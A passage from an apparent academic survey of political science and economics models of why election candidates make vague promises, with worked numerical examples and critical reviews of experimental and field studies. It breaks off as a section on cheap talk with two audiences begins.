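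In the baseline treatment, neither candidate's colour was public. In the other treatment, everyone knew that one candidate was grey and would promise grey. A white or black opponent can't beat the grey candidate by naming their own colour, because at most seven of the 15 voters want it. The researchers therefore expected vague platforms to be more common in this treatment and to receive more votes, at least among participants who understood the game.

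White and black candidates chose the vague platform 29% of the time in the baseline and 28% of the time against a known centrist. When a vague candidate faced one who promised grey, 54% of white and black voters supported the vague candidate in the baseline and 63% in the known-centrist treatment. Voters therefore responded to the treatment as predicted, but candidates on average did not. White and black candidates promised their own colour about 60% of the time.

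Support for the vague candidate was also too low to fit the theory, under which she would always beat a centrist. Nine of the voters in each election were white or black, and she needed eight votes to win. With the support of 54 to 63% of those nine, she would get about five or six votes on average, and almost no grey voters would vote for her to make up the difference.

These votes also do not show that people drew conclusions from their own colour. In *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences*, white and black players earned 15 points if their own colour won, 8 if grey won and 5 if the opposite colour won. Someone who made the full inference would value the vague candidate at about 11.5 points, but someone who thought the odds were even would still value her at 10, which is more than the 8 from grey. On a scale from 0 to 1, grey is worth only 0.3, so these voters have intense preferences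 in Aragones and Postlewaite's sense, and a coin toss should be enough to attract them. The researchers set the value of grey low to offset participants' common risk aversion and based their conclusions on differences between groups instead of levels.

One of those differences supports the theory. The researchers tested whether participants understood that a ball drawn from an unknown urn is evidence about the next ball from the same urn, and about a quarter did. Candidates who passed this test chose the vague platform 30% of the time in the baseline and 46% of the time against a known centrist. Candidates who failed chose it only 20% of the time against the centrist.

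Among voters, however, understanding correlation made little difference. The treatment raised support for vague candidates from 51% to 73% among voters who did well in a separate game about anticipating other people's guesses, but hardly changed it among other voters. This result fits poorly with a theory that depends on voters learning from their own preferences.

After their experiment, Tolvanen and colleagues suggest that voters may overestimate how many people share their preferences, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. In their formula, a person whose correct estimate would be α believes α + (1 − α)β, where β measures the bias. If the correct estimate is 0.5 and the bias is 0.25, the person believes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, the same as the rational left-wing voter in the earlier example. A voter could therefore trust a vague candidate without understanding correlation.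 The idea is plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

### Who ends up disappointed

Once a vague candidate takes office, she has to choose a policy, and one wing of her supporters gets the one it likes least. Tolvanen puts the disappointed share at q, which is 15% in the example. That is correct if the winner comes from the larger wing, but a quarter of vague candidates come from the smaller one, and a winner from that wing disappoints 45% of the electorate. On average, a vague winner disappoints 22.5% of the electorate, or three in eight of the people who voted for her. The centrists, another 40%, lose either way, so at most 45% of the electorate gets what it wanted.

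Tolvanen sees this pattern in the history of Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ). The party won almost 27% of the vote in 1999 and entered government, where it alienated many of its working-class voters with largely neoliberal economic reforms. In 2002 it won 10%. The Finns Party won almost 18% in 2015, joined a right-wing coalition and had fallen to 8% in a poll the following year. Both cases fit the model, but a party that enters government can lose support for other reasons, such as compromises with its partners or quarrels among its leaders.

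Before they know who is running, voters might even wish to ban vague platforms. In the example, all voters would prefer a ban if wing voters valued the centre at between about 0.55 and 0.625, yet candidates would still be vague without one. A ban helps wing voters when a left-wing candidate faces a right-wing one. It forces both to be clear, so the larger wing wins, and each wing voter thinks his own wing is probably the larger. If both candidates were vague, voters couldn't tell them apart and each would have an equal chance of winning. Wing voters would oppose a ban if one candidate were a known centrist, because only a vague opponent could beat him.

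### Coded appeals to one group

A vague candidate can also try to persuade a small group that she is on its side by using a dog whistle, a phrase that has a special meaning for that group but seems unremarkable to everyone else. Tolvanen cites research by Bethany Albertson, who found veiled biblical references in speeches by Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Devout Christians recognised them, but other listeners didn't notice. In the model, a dog whistle makes the target group think the candidate is more likely to be one of them, without changing anyone else's beliefs.

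To see when this is useful, suppose that a candidate rules out the centre and has two audiences. Her main audience makes up 60% of the electorate in one state and 48% in the other, while a small religious group makes up 5% in both. As before, a non-centrist candidate has a 75% chance of belonging to the main audience in the first state and a 25% chance in the second. Members of the main audience learn a little from their own views and think it about 53% likely that she agrees with them. Members of the religious group learn nothing from theirs and stay at 50%. If both groups score the centre at 0.52, she wins the main audience but not the religious group, so she loses the election whenever the main audience is at 48%. A biblical phrase that raises the religious group's estimate to 60% would give her 53% of the vote in that case.

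The main audience was already voting for the candidate, so the phrase helps by reaching the group with the least reason to think she resembles them. The size of this group matters less than one might expect because its beliefs depend on how much its share differs between the two states.

This calculation assumes that voters don't consider what a tied election would imply. If they did, they would realize that a tie is much more likely when her two groups add up to 53% than when they add up to 65%. The main audience would then suspect that the total was 53%, the case in which she probably disagrees with them. Few real voters think this way, so perhaps the more serious weakness is that a code is easy to copy. Tolvanen treats the ability to use it as a sign that the candidate resembles the people who understand it, but a speechwriter can put a line of scripture into anyone's speech.

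## Why would a candidate stay vague when voters dislike it?

Vagueness can attract some voters, either because they like a gamble or because they expect the candidate to take their side. A candidate may also stay vague because she wants room to act once she is in office, or because she does not yet know what she ought to promise. Risk-averse voters punish a platform that amounts to a lottery over policies, so she has to gain something she values more than the votes she loses.

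### Freedom in office

Aragonès and Neeman assume that candidates want to win and, if they do, to have as much freedom in office as possible. A winner who has promised little can respond to events or offer her policies to lobbies in return for support. The candidates have no convictions of their own and don't know exactly where the median voter stands. The two candidates first choose their ideologies simultaneously. Once these are public, they simultaneously choose how vague to be, and then people vote.

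In the simpler version of the model, a candidate can be left, centre or right. Voters choose by ideology first, and the clearer of two centrists wins. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a candidate with a clear platform and 12 to one with a vague platform, who has more freedom in office. If both candidates are centrists, both have to be clear, and each can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5. If one moves to the left, voters can tell them apart by ideology, and neither loses votes by being vague. The left-wing candidate now wins only if left-wing voters are a majority, but winning is worth 12 to him. Moving left is worthwhile if the chance of a left-wing majority is above 5/12, or about 42%, even though he had a 50% chance of winning as a centrist.

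Shops may spread out for a similar reason. Two shops at opposite ends of town can both charge more than two next door to each other, which have to compete on price. Voters in the model dislike vagueness much as shoppers dislike high prices, and candidates who differ in ideology compete less closely, so both can be vaguer.

Aragonès and Neeman also solve a version with quadratic losses, in which the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Winning is worth k plus the square of the distance the candidate may move from her stated ideology. If k is above about 2.06, both candidates stand at 0.5 and are perfectly clear. If k is below 1.33, they stand at −0.25 and 1.25, beyond any position the median voter could hold, and both are vague. Between those values of k, either outcome is possible. When k is 1, the left candidate keeps open every policy from about −2.1 to 1.6, and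 the right candidate every policy from −0.6 to 3.1. These ranges overlap so much that the two candidates could easily carry out the same policy despite their different ideologies.

This depends on candidates choosing their ideology before they choose how vague to be. If they made both choices at once, each could gain by moving towards the other, and they would never settle on different ideologies. The assumed order is reasonable, since a candidate joins a party long before she has to answer detailed questions. But the model assumes that candidates want freedom without explaining why, and voters gain nothing from that freedom.

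### An incumbent who blurs her record

A party in government reveals its views through what it does, so it can't hide them just by speaking vaguely. *The Politics of Ambiguity* (Alesina and Cukierman, 1987) models a governing party whose preferred policy changes over time, though its current preference helps predict later ones. At the start of its term, before it knows what it will want, the party decides how precisely its procedures will control policy. It then learns its preference and acts. Voters see only the result, which includes random noise, and use it to guess what the party would do with a second term. After the election, the winner does whatever it likes because it faces no further election.

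If the party has perfect control over policy, voters in the model know what it wants, so it has no reason to depart from its preferred policy. With some noise, it can act more moderately than it would like and leave voters unsure of its preferences. Voters expect this and allow for it, so on average they aren't fooled.

The party can still gain by staying vague. Suppose that its favourite policy next term will be either 1 or 3, with equal probability, that the opposition would choose 0, and that the party's loss is the squared distance from its favourite. Winning is then worth 1 to it in the first case and 9 in the second. If voters know which case they are in, they re-elect the party with a probability of 70% in the first and 30% in the second. If they can't tell, they expect a policy of 2 on average and re-elect it with a probability of 50%. The overall chance of winning is 50% either way,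 but vagueness raises the party's chance from 30% to 50% in the case where winning is worth 9. Its expected gain from the election therefore rises from 1.7 to 2.5.

The party has to weigh this gain against the loss from missing its policy targets and from spending its first term on a policy it doesn't quite want. Alesina and Cukierman show that the gain outweighs the loss under some conditions, including some where the median voter is mildly risk averse. For this to happen, the party also has to care about the future, and its views have to last long enough for voters to learn from its record. A party that cares only about holding office chooses no noise when voters are risk averse. In the example, winning would be worth the same to such a party in both cases, so it would gain nothing by concealing which one it was in.

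The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of noise, since it assumes that perfect control reveals the party's preferences, not just its policy. If voters could see only the exact policy, the party would still have a reason to move it towards the centre. On the other hand, Alesina and Cukierman point out that a party has a stronger incentive to be vague if it can make what it tells voters less clear without losing control of the policy.

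### Donors and primaries

A candidate may stay vague because she needs both votes from the centre and money from donors at the extremes. In *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections* (Alesina and Holden, 2008), each candidate knows her own favourite policy, but everyone else knows only that she is one of two types, such as a radical or a moderate left-winger. Each candidate announces a range of policies. A donor at each end of the spectrum then decides how much to give, and the money helps win votes. The winner carries out the policy she likes best within her range.

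If the radical and the moderate announce the same range, donors and voters have to treat either one as something in between. Both types will keep doing this only if each prefers it to being clear. Suppose a known radical would win 40% of the time and a known moderate 50%. If a candidate who might be either wins 45% of the time, the moderate will make her views plain, and anyone who stays vague will look like a radical. But if a candidate who might be either wins 52% of the time, neither type has a reason to make its views plain.

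Alesina and Holden find no equilibrium in which candidates stay vague when all shifts in the median voter's position within some range are equally likely. In that case, moving in one direction always improves a candidate's chances, so one of the two types wants to be clear. Candidates do stay vague under a different distribution, in which each additional dollar wins more votes than the last, and Alesina and Holden suspect that this condition is necessary. They think it plausible when a campaign has little money, because it has to pay for headquarters and television time before it can persuade anybody. A well-funded presidential campaign is probably past that point, so the argument looks weakest for the campaigns with the most money.

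Alesina and Holden's other reason for vagueness doesn't depend on donors. Two candidates are competing for their party's nomination and don't know whom the other party will choose. A candidate who reveals her exact views in the primary can't credibly change them afterwards. If she stays vague, she keeps the option of deciding whether to be clear once she knows her opponent. If she already knows whom she will face, she has no reason to stay vague unless donors give her one. Alesina and Holden add that a long voting record in the Senate makes it harder to be vague, which fits the common view that such a record is a liability for a presidential candidate.

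In Meirowitz (2005), *Informational Party Primaries and Strategic Ambiguity*, candidates delay committing to a policy because they don't know what voters want, and primary votes help reveal it. Suppose the median voter is at either 0.3 or 0.7. A candidate who commits to 0.5 before the primary will lose to an opponent who waits, learns the median voter's position and promises exactly that. So candidates put off making promises for fear of facing a better-informed rival in the general election. This explanation depends on people revealing their preferences through their primary votes. It also gives a candidate no reason to stay vague after the primary, once she has learned what voters want.

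### How much freedom voters should want

A politician may also be waiting for facts about the policy itself. In that case voters have an interest in leaving her free to choose later, even if they are risk averse. *Electoral ambiguity and political representation* (Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, 2017) models this situation. Each candidate announces a set of policies she will choose from, and voters elect one of them. Only after the election does the winner privately learn which policy would be best for the median voter, and she then chooses from the set she announced. Everyone knows from the start which way each candidate leans and how far.

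Suppose a city is electing a mayor who will set the road repair budget after the election, once she has received an engineers' survey. For the median voter, the right change in the budget depends on the survey and is equally likely to be anything from a $10 million cut to a $10 million increase. One candidate likes public works and will always want to spend $4 million more than the median voter would. The voter's loss is the square of the difference, in millions of dollars, between the right change and the actual one.

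If the candidate promises to leave the budget alone, the expected loss is 33.3, which is the variance of the right change. Voters dislike this variance as much as the variance from a lottery platform, but here the clear promise causes it, because the promised policy stays fixed when the right one changes. If she promises nothing, she adapts to the survey but always overspends by $4 million, so the expected loss is 16.

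She can do better for them by promising not to raise the budget by more than $6 million. This limit matters only if the survey shows that the right rise is more than $2 million, which happens 40% of the time. In the other 60% she overspends by $4 million as before, for a loss of 16. When the limit holds her back, the right rise is between $2 million and $10 million, so $6 million is correct on average and the expected loss is the variance over that range, 5.3. The overall expected loss is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 5.3, or about 11.7. A tighter limit would stop her too often when the roads were bad, and a looser one would let her overspend more often.

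In slides from 2015 with the same title, Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton show that, for a broad class of probability distributions, the best platform limits how far the politician can go in the direction she leans and otherwise leaves her free. Their summary for the *American Journal of Political Science* (2017) compares such platforms to real pledges. In 2015 the British Conservatives promised to increase health funding by at least £8 billion, and in 2008 Barack Obama promised that no family making less than $250,000 a year would pay more tax. Each promise ruled out what doubtful voters might have feared from the party making it and left the rest open.

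How tight the limit should be depends on how far the politician leans. The table continues the road example, in which a promise of no change always has a loss of 33.3.

| She wants to overspend by | Best limit on a rise | Loss with no limit | Loss with the best limit | Average change under the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $8m | 4 | 3.5 | +$1.6m |
| $4m | $6m | 16 | 11.7 | +$2.4m |
| $6m | $4m | 36 | 21.6 | +$2.4m |
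| $8m | $2m | 64 | 29.9 | +$1.6m |
| $10m | $0 | 100 | 33.3 | $0 |

Political theorists have long argued over whether a representative should be a delegate, who does what voters tell her, or a trustee, who uses her own judgement. In this model the answer depends on how much she and the voters disagree. If she shares their aims, they should want a trustee. In the example, they should want a delegate only if she leans by $10 million or more, and a mix of the two if she leans by less.

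### Why the favourite takes too much

Candidates choose the platforms, though. If the candidate's rival wants to underspend by $4 million, neither has an advantage, and both offer the limits that are best for voters. If he wants to underspend by $4.5 million, the best platform he can offer gives voters a loss of 14.2, so the candidate no longer has to keep their loss down to 11.7. She can raise her limit from $6 million to about $10.4 million before voters prefer him. If he wants to underspend by $5 million, his best platform gives voters a loss of 16.7, and she can win with no limit.

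A small advantage gives the candidate so much freedom because loosening the limit hardly hurts voters at first. Raising it from $6 million to $7 million adds only about 0.2 to their loss. Voters would still prefer the tighter limit, but no candidate is offering it.

The vaguer candidate therefore wins, but not because she is vague, since she would also have won with a $6 million limit. A study that compared winners with losers could easily mistake this for evidence that voters like vagueness. In *Does fortune favour the vague in election campaigns?* (2017), Kartik and colleagues apply the idea to Theresa May, who had a large lead when she called that year's British election. They contrast her manifesto, which they put at 25 pages, with her predecessor's 120-page one. The example is only suggestive, because page count is a crude measure of vagueness and because, for the short manifesto, they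 link to a newspaper article from April, when the campaign had barely begun.

If luck or personal appeal also affects the result, either candidate may win. Neither then offers exactly the limit that is best for voters, but Kartik and colleagues find that their platforms get closer to it the more the candidates care about holding office.

Voters are better off even with an excessively vague winner than with a ban on vague platforms. Under a ban, both candidates would promise to leave the road budget alone, and voters' loss would be 33.3, compared with 16 under a mayor who promised nothing. But in Callander and Wilson's model, a ban would help the median voter. Candidates in that model learn nothing after the election, so voters don't benefit from leaving them free to choose.

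### When the candidates move apart

More polarised candidates may be less vague. Suppose one wants to overspend and the other wants to underspend by the same amount. If that amount is $2 million, each can move the budget by up to $8 million in the direction they favour. If it is $8 million, voters trust neither very far, and each has to accept a limit of $2 million. But when only one candidate becomes more extreme, the other gains an advantage and can be vaguer, as the mayor was when her rival's lean grew from $4 million to $5 million.

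Tighter limits also affect what politicians do in office. In the table, a mayor who wants to overspend by $8 million raises the budget by $1.6 million on average, the same as one who wants to overspend by $2 million. The difference between the two sides' average budgets is largest when each leans by $5 million, and shrinks as they lean further. Kartik and colleagues conclude that the gap between two parties' policies may be a poor measure of how far apart the politicians' preferences are.

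These results require that promises bind the winner and that candidates can't make a promise depend on the facts. If a mayor could commit to spending whatever the engineers recommended, she would not need discretion, and the voter would lose nothing. That sounds feasible for roads if the city publishes the survey. It is much less feasible for a war or a recession, when no single report can establish what the government should do, and Kartik and colleagues think it reasonable to rule out such promises.

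### Open options and hidden intentions

Two candidates might both promise to raise the road budget by no more than $10 million. One is waiting for a survey and will base the increase on its results. The other has already decided on $10 million and hopes voters will expect about half that. Voters can benefit only from the first candidate's vagueness.

The politicians in Kartik and colleagues' model are at least partly waiting for information. Meirowitz's candidates are waiting for it too. They want it in order to win, but the promises they eventually make should be closer to what voters want. Alesina and Holden's candidates know from the start what they would do, and so does an incumbent in Alesina and Cukierman's model once it has learned its preference. Aragonès and Neeman's candidates could be in either position, since a winner can use her freedom to respond to a crisis or to do a favour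 for a lobby.

A voter can't tell from the wording of a promise which kind of vagueness he is hearing, so he has to look at what the candidate knows and what she is giving up. The mayor with an unpublished study of job losses can't truthfully say that she is waiting for its results. A candidate who is really waiting can usually name what she is waiting for and how it might change her decision. The direction of the promise also matters. If she is known for spending freely, a promise never to cut the road budget restrains her very little, while a limit on increases might restrain her more. Even then, her reasons can be mixed. The favourite who set her limit at $10.4 million needed some of that freedom to respond to the survey, and took the rest because her rival was too weak to stop her.

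Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, describe conditions under which voters prefer a politician they know disagrees with them to one whose views are too uncertain. A candidate with unpopular views may then do better to admit them than to hide them.

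## Do voters and parties behave as the models predict?

The models differ on how vagueness affects a candidate's support. In Aragonès and Neeman's model it loses votes, in Shepsle's the effect depends on voters' taste for risk, and in Tolvanen's a vague candidate can be the more popular one. Election results can't easily show which is right, because candidates choose when to be vague and presumably avoid it in front of audiences who would mind. Voters also learn more about candidates they already like, so someone who dislikes a candidate and knows little about her plans may have disliked her first. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, avoided both problems by using invented candidates.

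### Choosing between a point and a range

In August 2007 they surveyed 1,001 American adults online. Each respondent picked one of seven levels of government services, from a large increase to a large decrease, and then chose between pairs of candidates on that issue alone. One candidate in each pair named a level. The other left three neighbouring levels open, for example by promising an increase without saying how much, and a bracket on a diagram marked them. Like the mayor's "$15 to $18", this was a range with no probabilities given. Half the respondents saw candidates identified only by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican. The researchers varied the candidates' positions at random and collected 2,540 choices.

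Most people chose the candidate closer to them, treating the middle of the vague candidate's range as that candidate's position. The table shows the share who chose the vague candidate when the race was close.

| Situation | Letters only | Party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate one step closer | 22% | 24% |
| Tie: precise candidate at the middle of the vague range | 32% | 50% |
| Tie: voter halfway between the precise candidate and the middle of the range | 64% | 62% |
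| Vague candidate one step closer | 79% | 72% |

If voters had quadratic losses, the vague candidate would lose both kinds of tie. When candidates are identified only by letters, she loses the first kind by about two to one and wins the second by nearly the same ratio.

Nearly all the models have trouble explaining this difference. Suppose a voter wants a small increase in services, and a vague candidate promises an increase of unstated size, which will put her zero, one or two steps from the voter. A rival who promises a medium increase is one step above the voter's position, and a rival who promises to leave services alone is one step below it. Models in which only distances matter, including Callander and Wilson's, where voters compare the candidates' distances, treat the voter's choice as the same in both cases. The mix of distances wasn't identical in the two kinds of tie, but it would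 have to matter a great deal to produce a gap of 32 points.

Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that when vagueness is the only difference between two candidates, respondents may read the description as implied criticism or treat vagueness as a character flaw. Another possibility is that voters respond to the direction of change a candidate offers. In the example, the voter wants an increase in services, and when the rival promises to leave them alone, only the vague candidate offers any increase.

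The researchers conclude that vagueness does not repel voters on average. Their average for ties between lettered candidates is 48%, but it weights both kinds of tie equally, so it is a poor guide to either. In a stricter comparison, they showed the same people matched pairs in which a precise candidate at the middle of the range replaced the vague one. Vagueness gained lettered candidates 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and candidates with party labels 2.1 points. The 0.8-point figure leaves out the ties in which vague lettered candidates did worst, because replacing the vague candidate there would have produced two identical candidates.

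### Does taste for risk explain it?

At the end of the survey, respondents said whether they preferred to take risks, preferred to avoid them, or had no preference. More than half chose the first or last option. When candidates were identified by letters, respondents who preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague one. When candidates had party labels, the gap was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

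This gives Shepsle's theory some support, but the theory concerns attitudes to risk on a particular issue. A general question about risk is a crude measure of those attitudes, because someone who enjoys skydiving may still be very cautious about hospital policy.

A better test uses the cases in which the precise candidate promised exactly what the respondent wanted. The vague candidate could not improve on that, so neither a taste for gambling nor optimism about her position gave any reason to choose her. Still, 25% of respondents chose her when the candidates were identified by letter, and 40% did when they were identified by party. Careless answers could account for some of this, since Tomz and Van Houweling had found an error rate of about 15% in earlier work. When the precise candidate was at the middle of the range but not at the respondent's position, the vague candidate's share rose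 only to 34% with letters and 52% with parties. The researchers infer that gambling and optimism together explain about a quarter of her support in these cases.

The researchers think some respondents may have valued flexibility. People who were extremely sure of their own position were about 9 points less likely than others to choose a vague candidate identified only by a letter, though the estimate fell just short of conventional statistical significance. A voter who doesn't know how much the government should spend on schools has some reason to elect someone who will decide after learning more. Voters in Kartik and colleagues' model reason in roughly this way, but the invented candidates had no survey or report to wait for, so the result at most weakly supports the model.

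### Hopeful readings within a party

The survey also asked respondents to guess where a vague candidate actually stood within her range. When she was identified only by a letter, respondents showed no sign of wishful thinking, consistent with Page's doubts about hopeful readings. Independents placed her 0.01 steps closer to themselves than the middle of the range, and people with a party placed her 0.06 steps further away. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

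A party label changed this. Democrats and Republicans placed vague candidates from their own party 0.32 steps closer to themselves, but those from the other party only 0.11 steps further away, a difference that could be chance. A vague candidate should therefore gain among her own party's voters and lose little among the other party's. In the matched pairs, vagueness raised her support within her own party by 5.3 percentage points and had no net effect among the other party's supporters. The samples are small, though, and the 5.3-point gain comes from 114 matched pairs, in which seven choices moved towards the vague candidate and one moved away.

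Tolvanen's model also relies on hopeful readings, but it predicts them even without party labels, because a voter's own views are evidence about the candidate's. The guesses about lettered candidates don't support this prediction, or the idea that voters generally overestimate how many people agree with them. But they are not a clean test of the model, because Tolvanen's vague candidate rules out the centre and might belong to either wing, whereas the lettered candidates left open three adjacent levels. Nobody seems to have asked a national sample about a candidate who promises "anything but the centre", so the evidence on that kind of platform comes mainly from the Vienna experiment with coloured balls.

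### How vague real candidates are

To check that their invented candidates were realistic, Tomz and Van Houweling went through 44 debates from the 2008 presidential campaign, most of them in the primaries, and found 489 proposals about federal taxes. Of those about the level of a tax, 48% were precise, 41% gave a direction without an amount, 10% ruled out only an increase or only a cut, and 1% left everything open. So ranges like those in the experiment were common. Completely vague proposals were rare, and voters might react to them differently than to ranges.

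Candidates were also ambiguous in other ways. A few announced sweeping aims, such as a "fairer" tax system, without naming any tax. In a single debate, the Democratic congressman Dennis Kucinich said he would not raise taxes and then promised to repeal the Bush tax cuts for the richest Americans. Hillary Clinton declined to say whether she would raise the cap on payroll taxes because she didn't want to start negotiating before there was a bipartisan process. She was asking for freedom in office and presenting that as good judgement. The experiment described vagueness neutrally, so it left out such arguments. It also left out attacks by rivals. Gary Hart did well with vague promises in the 1984 Democratic primaries until Walter Mondale asked him "Where's the beef?" to attack their lack of substance.

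Counting proposals misses Page's tactic of talking about something else, because a candidate who never mentions taxes adds nothing to the 489. In a separate survey during the 2008 campaign, 51% of respondents said they hadn't heard John McCain say anything about government services, and 40% said the same of Barack Obama. Some of them weren't following the campaign, but respondents would also give this answer if a candidate had avoided the subject.

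### Parties that gain from broad appeals

Field studies can follow real votes, but they have to infer vagueness indirectly. Somer-Topcu (2015), in *Everything to Everyone*, infers it from how much voters disagree about where a party stands. If a party has persuaded different groups that it is close to each of them, those groups should place it at different points on the left-right scale. Her measure runs from 0, when everyone puts the party in the same place, to 1, when their answers are spread evenly over the scale. The average in her data is 0.40.

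The article's 2014 working-paper version covers 241 changes in vote share for 60 parties in nine Western European countries. When disagreement about a party rose by 0.1 between two elections, its vote share rose by about 2.3 percentage points, give or take 1.4. This is a large effect, since the average change in vote share, up or down, was 3.3 points. Contrary to Downs's model, a party that moved one point towards the average voter on a ten-point scale lost about 2.4 percentage points.

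Voters can disagree about a candidate's position without being uncertain about it. The restaurant owner who expects a $15 wage and the union organiser who expects $18 disagree about the mayor, but each may be quite sure. If both had guessed $16.50 without any confidence, they would agree and she would look clear. Voters can also disagree about a party that has said nothing vague. In 2001 the Danish Liberals moved to the centre on welfare and took a hard line on immigration. Voters who cared about different issues might place such a party differently even though it had been clear about both. Somer-Topcu measures the result of appealing to several groups by any means, including a platform that mixes clear positions on separate issues, which is not among the mayor's six replies.

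The direction of causation is also uncertain. People tend to read their own views into a party they like, so a party that attracts new voters for some other reason, such as a popular leader, may end up with supporters who place it at widely different points on the scale. The disagreement would then result from the party's success. Somer-Topcu mentions the Swedish Moderates, whose disagreement score rose from 0.21 to 0.30 in 2006 under a new leader while their vote share rose by 11 percentage points. By her estimate, the change in disagreement would account for only about two of those 11 points.

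She also finds evidence that broad appeals work by making parties seem closer. Taking experts' placement of a party as its true position, she finds that a voter 2.5 points away sees it about 0.7 points closer if disagreement is 0.6 than if it is 0.2. The effect also appears among people who don't identify with the party. Voters do seem to be reading these parties generously, though random guessing by those who know nothing about the party could explain part of the effect. Guesses scattered over the whole scale would bring a distant party closer on average, but they would also push a nearby party further away, and she finds no significant effect on voters who stand where the party does.

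### Parties and candidates that don't gain

Rogowski and Tucker (2018) also studied wide appeals and found that candidates who made them received less support. In their laboratory paper, Tolvanen and colleagues say that both results can be right, because the success of a vague platform in their model depends on what the opponent offers, how polarised voters are and what they believe about the candidate. The model does allow both results, but this doesn't show that the two studies differed in these ways.

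Han, in *Winning (or Losing) with Ambiguity*, argues more specifically that a party loses votes by being vague about its main issue and gains them by being vague about a secondary one. A green party could then be vague about pensions but not about coal. This is plausible but doesn't obviously fit Somer-Topcu's result. She found that parties gained votes from disagreement on the left-right scale, which is the main dimension of competition for most of the parties she studied. The two are consistent only if much of that disagreement came from issues that mattered less to the party. Bergman and Efe (2025), in *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone*, point to the electoral risks of a more diverse agenda for parties that represent one region or ethnic group. Adding issues isn't the same as blurring a position, but these parties have an unusually clear main issue, which they could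 neglect by adding others.

Han argues in *Rationality of Irrationality* that vagueness works by drawing attention away from an issue, because voters who can't tell where a party stands on it compare parties on other issues instead. This is close to Page's theory, except that the party doesn't have to stay silent, since a vague enough statement about pensions, for example, has the same effect. Han's argument also explains why vagueness should fail on a party's main issue, since a green party can hardly draw attention away from the environment.

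### Who chooses to be vague

Other studies examine which parties and candidates are vague, not whether vagueness wins them votes. Bräuninger and Giger (2018) found that European parties' manifestos became more ambiguous when voters' preferences were further apart. Asako's model predicts this, since a lottery between left and right works only if few voters are in the centre. Aragones and Postlewaite's model and Tolvanen's also predict it, at least roughly, because in each a vague candidate needs supporters at both ends. The finding therefore supports this group of models but doesn't show which of them is right. It is also compatible with Kartik and colleagues' result that polarisation can make platforms clearer, because that result concerns candidates who have moved apart, not voters.

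Han (2020), in *Beclouding Party Position as an Electoral Strategy*, found that Western European parties facing polarised voters blurred their positions on secondary issues but took clearer positions on the issues they cared about most. Tolvanen and colleagues count Han's work as support for their theory, but only the result on secondary issues supports it. The result on main issues is the opposite of what models of intense preferences predict, because a party's voters presumably feel most strongly about those issues and so should be least satisfied with a compromise and most willing to gamble on a vague position.

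Milita, Ryan and Simas (2014) studied how clearly candidates for the US House of Representatives stated their positions on the Iraq War and gay marriage. Those who held minority views were more likely to be vague or silent. This fits Tolvanen's argument that a candidate who would lose by being clear risks little by being vague. It fits Page's theory equally well, and because the researchers grouped vagueness with silence, their result can't distinguish between the two theories. They also expected these candidates to become vaguer as an issue became more prominent, but did not find this. Tolvanen and colleagues reply that the effect depends on how much a candidate's potential supporters dislike the centrist policy, which average prominence doesn't measure. A simpler explanation might be that prominence gives candidates more reason to hide an unpopular view, but also makes voters more likely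 to notice their silence.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a party is being vague. Rovny and Polk (2018) describe a dispute over the economic policies of Europe's radical-right parties. Some researchers think these parties are moving left to win over workers who have given up on social democracy, while others think they are deliberately unclear because any definite position would divide their supporters. The two can look alike in the data, because if a right-wing party stops saying anything definite about taxes, and people who can't place it tend to choose the middle of the scale, its average position will appear to move left. Rovny and Polk count both taking no position and taking several as blurring, but these correspond to different models. The first is Page's tactic, and the second is closer to a lottery platform.

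### Clear content, unclear audience

Sharma and Bhatt (2026), in *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences*, measure vagueness in the messages themselves, using 5,000 Twitter and Facebook posts by 505 members of the US Congress from 2013 and 2014. Human coders labelled each post's purpose, whether its tone was partisan, and whether it was meant for a national audience or the politician's own constituents. By this measure, a post is clear if the coders chose the same label. Average agreement was above 99% on all three questions.

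The main exception was the audience for posts about the politician's district, on which coders' agreement was 1.79 percentage points lower than for posts attacking an opponent. They had no more trouble with the purpose or tone of these posts. Sharma and Bhatt give the example of a ribbon-cutting. Everyone can see what the politician is doing, but she might be informing her district or showing the rest of the country that she gets things done.

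The agreement figures are much weaker than they look, because only 159 of the 5,000 posts had more than one judgement, and a post with a single judgement automatically counts as full agreement. If all the disagreement comes from those 159 posts, average agreement among them was about 88% on purpose, 85% on audience and 81% on tone, so coders found partisan tone harder to judge than audience. The lower score for district posts comes from roughly seven posts out of 152. Sharma and Bhatt report similar patterns within the 159 posts, but this is a small sample to divide into nine types of message.

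Even a solid version of this result would not test the election models, because a post with an unclear audience can still state a perfectly clear policy. For the same reason, this isn't one of the mayor's six replies. It was also an outsider who judged the audience unclear, and the people who live near the new bridge may have had no doubt that the post was for them.

### Models without a test

None of these studies tests the models in which a candidate accepts a loss of votes in return for something else. To test Aragonès and Neeman's model, researchers would need to know how much freedom winners wanted and what they did with it. The incumbent in Alesina and Cukierman's model is ambiguous through policy rather than speech, so a test would have to compare what a government did with what it was trying to do. The models by Alesina and Holden and by Meirowitz make predictions about primaries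 that the debate data might help to check, since most of the 44 debates took place before the nominations. Researchers could check whether the same candidate became clearer once she knew her opponent, or once the primary voters had shown what they wanted.

Kartik and colleagues' model would be easier to test than the others because it predicts a specific kind of promise, one that limits how far the candidate will go in the direction he leans. A Republican who promises a tax cut of unstated size doesn't fit this prediction, because he leaves open the large cut that a doubtful voter would fear. In the 2008 debates, proposals that gave a direction but no amount were four times as common as those that ruled out only an increase or only a cut. Using these proposals to test the model would require sorting them by which way each candidate was known to lean.

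## How does a second audience change what a speaker can credibly say?

The election models concern what a candidate will do, while cheap talk usually concerns a fact that only the speaker knows. Suppose a company director knows whether this year's profits are strong or weak. She wants the bond-rating agency to think they are strong and the trade union to think they are weak. In private, she would tell each whatever suited her, so neither would have any reason to listen. If both hear the same statement, though, a lie that helps her with one hurts her with the other. Farrell and Gibbons showed that this can be enough to make her honest. They also showed that adding a second listener can make a speaker lose the trust of someone who would have believed her in private.

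### The model

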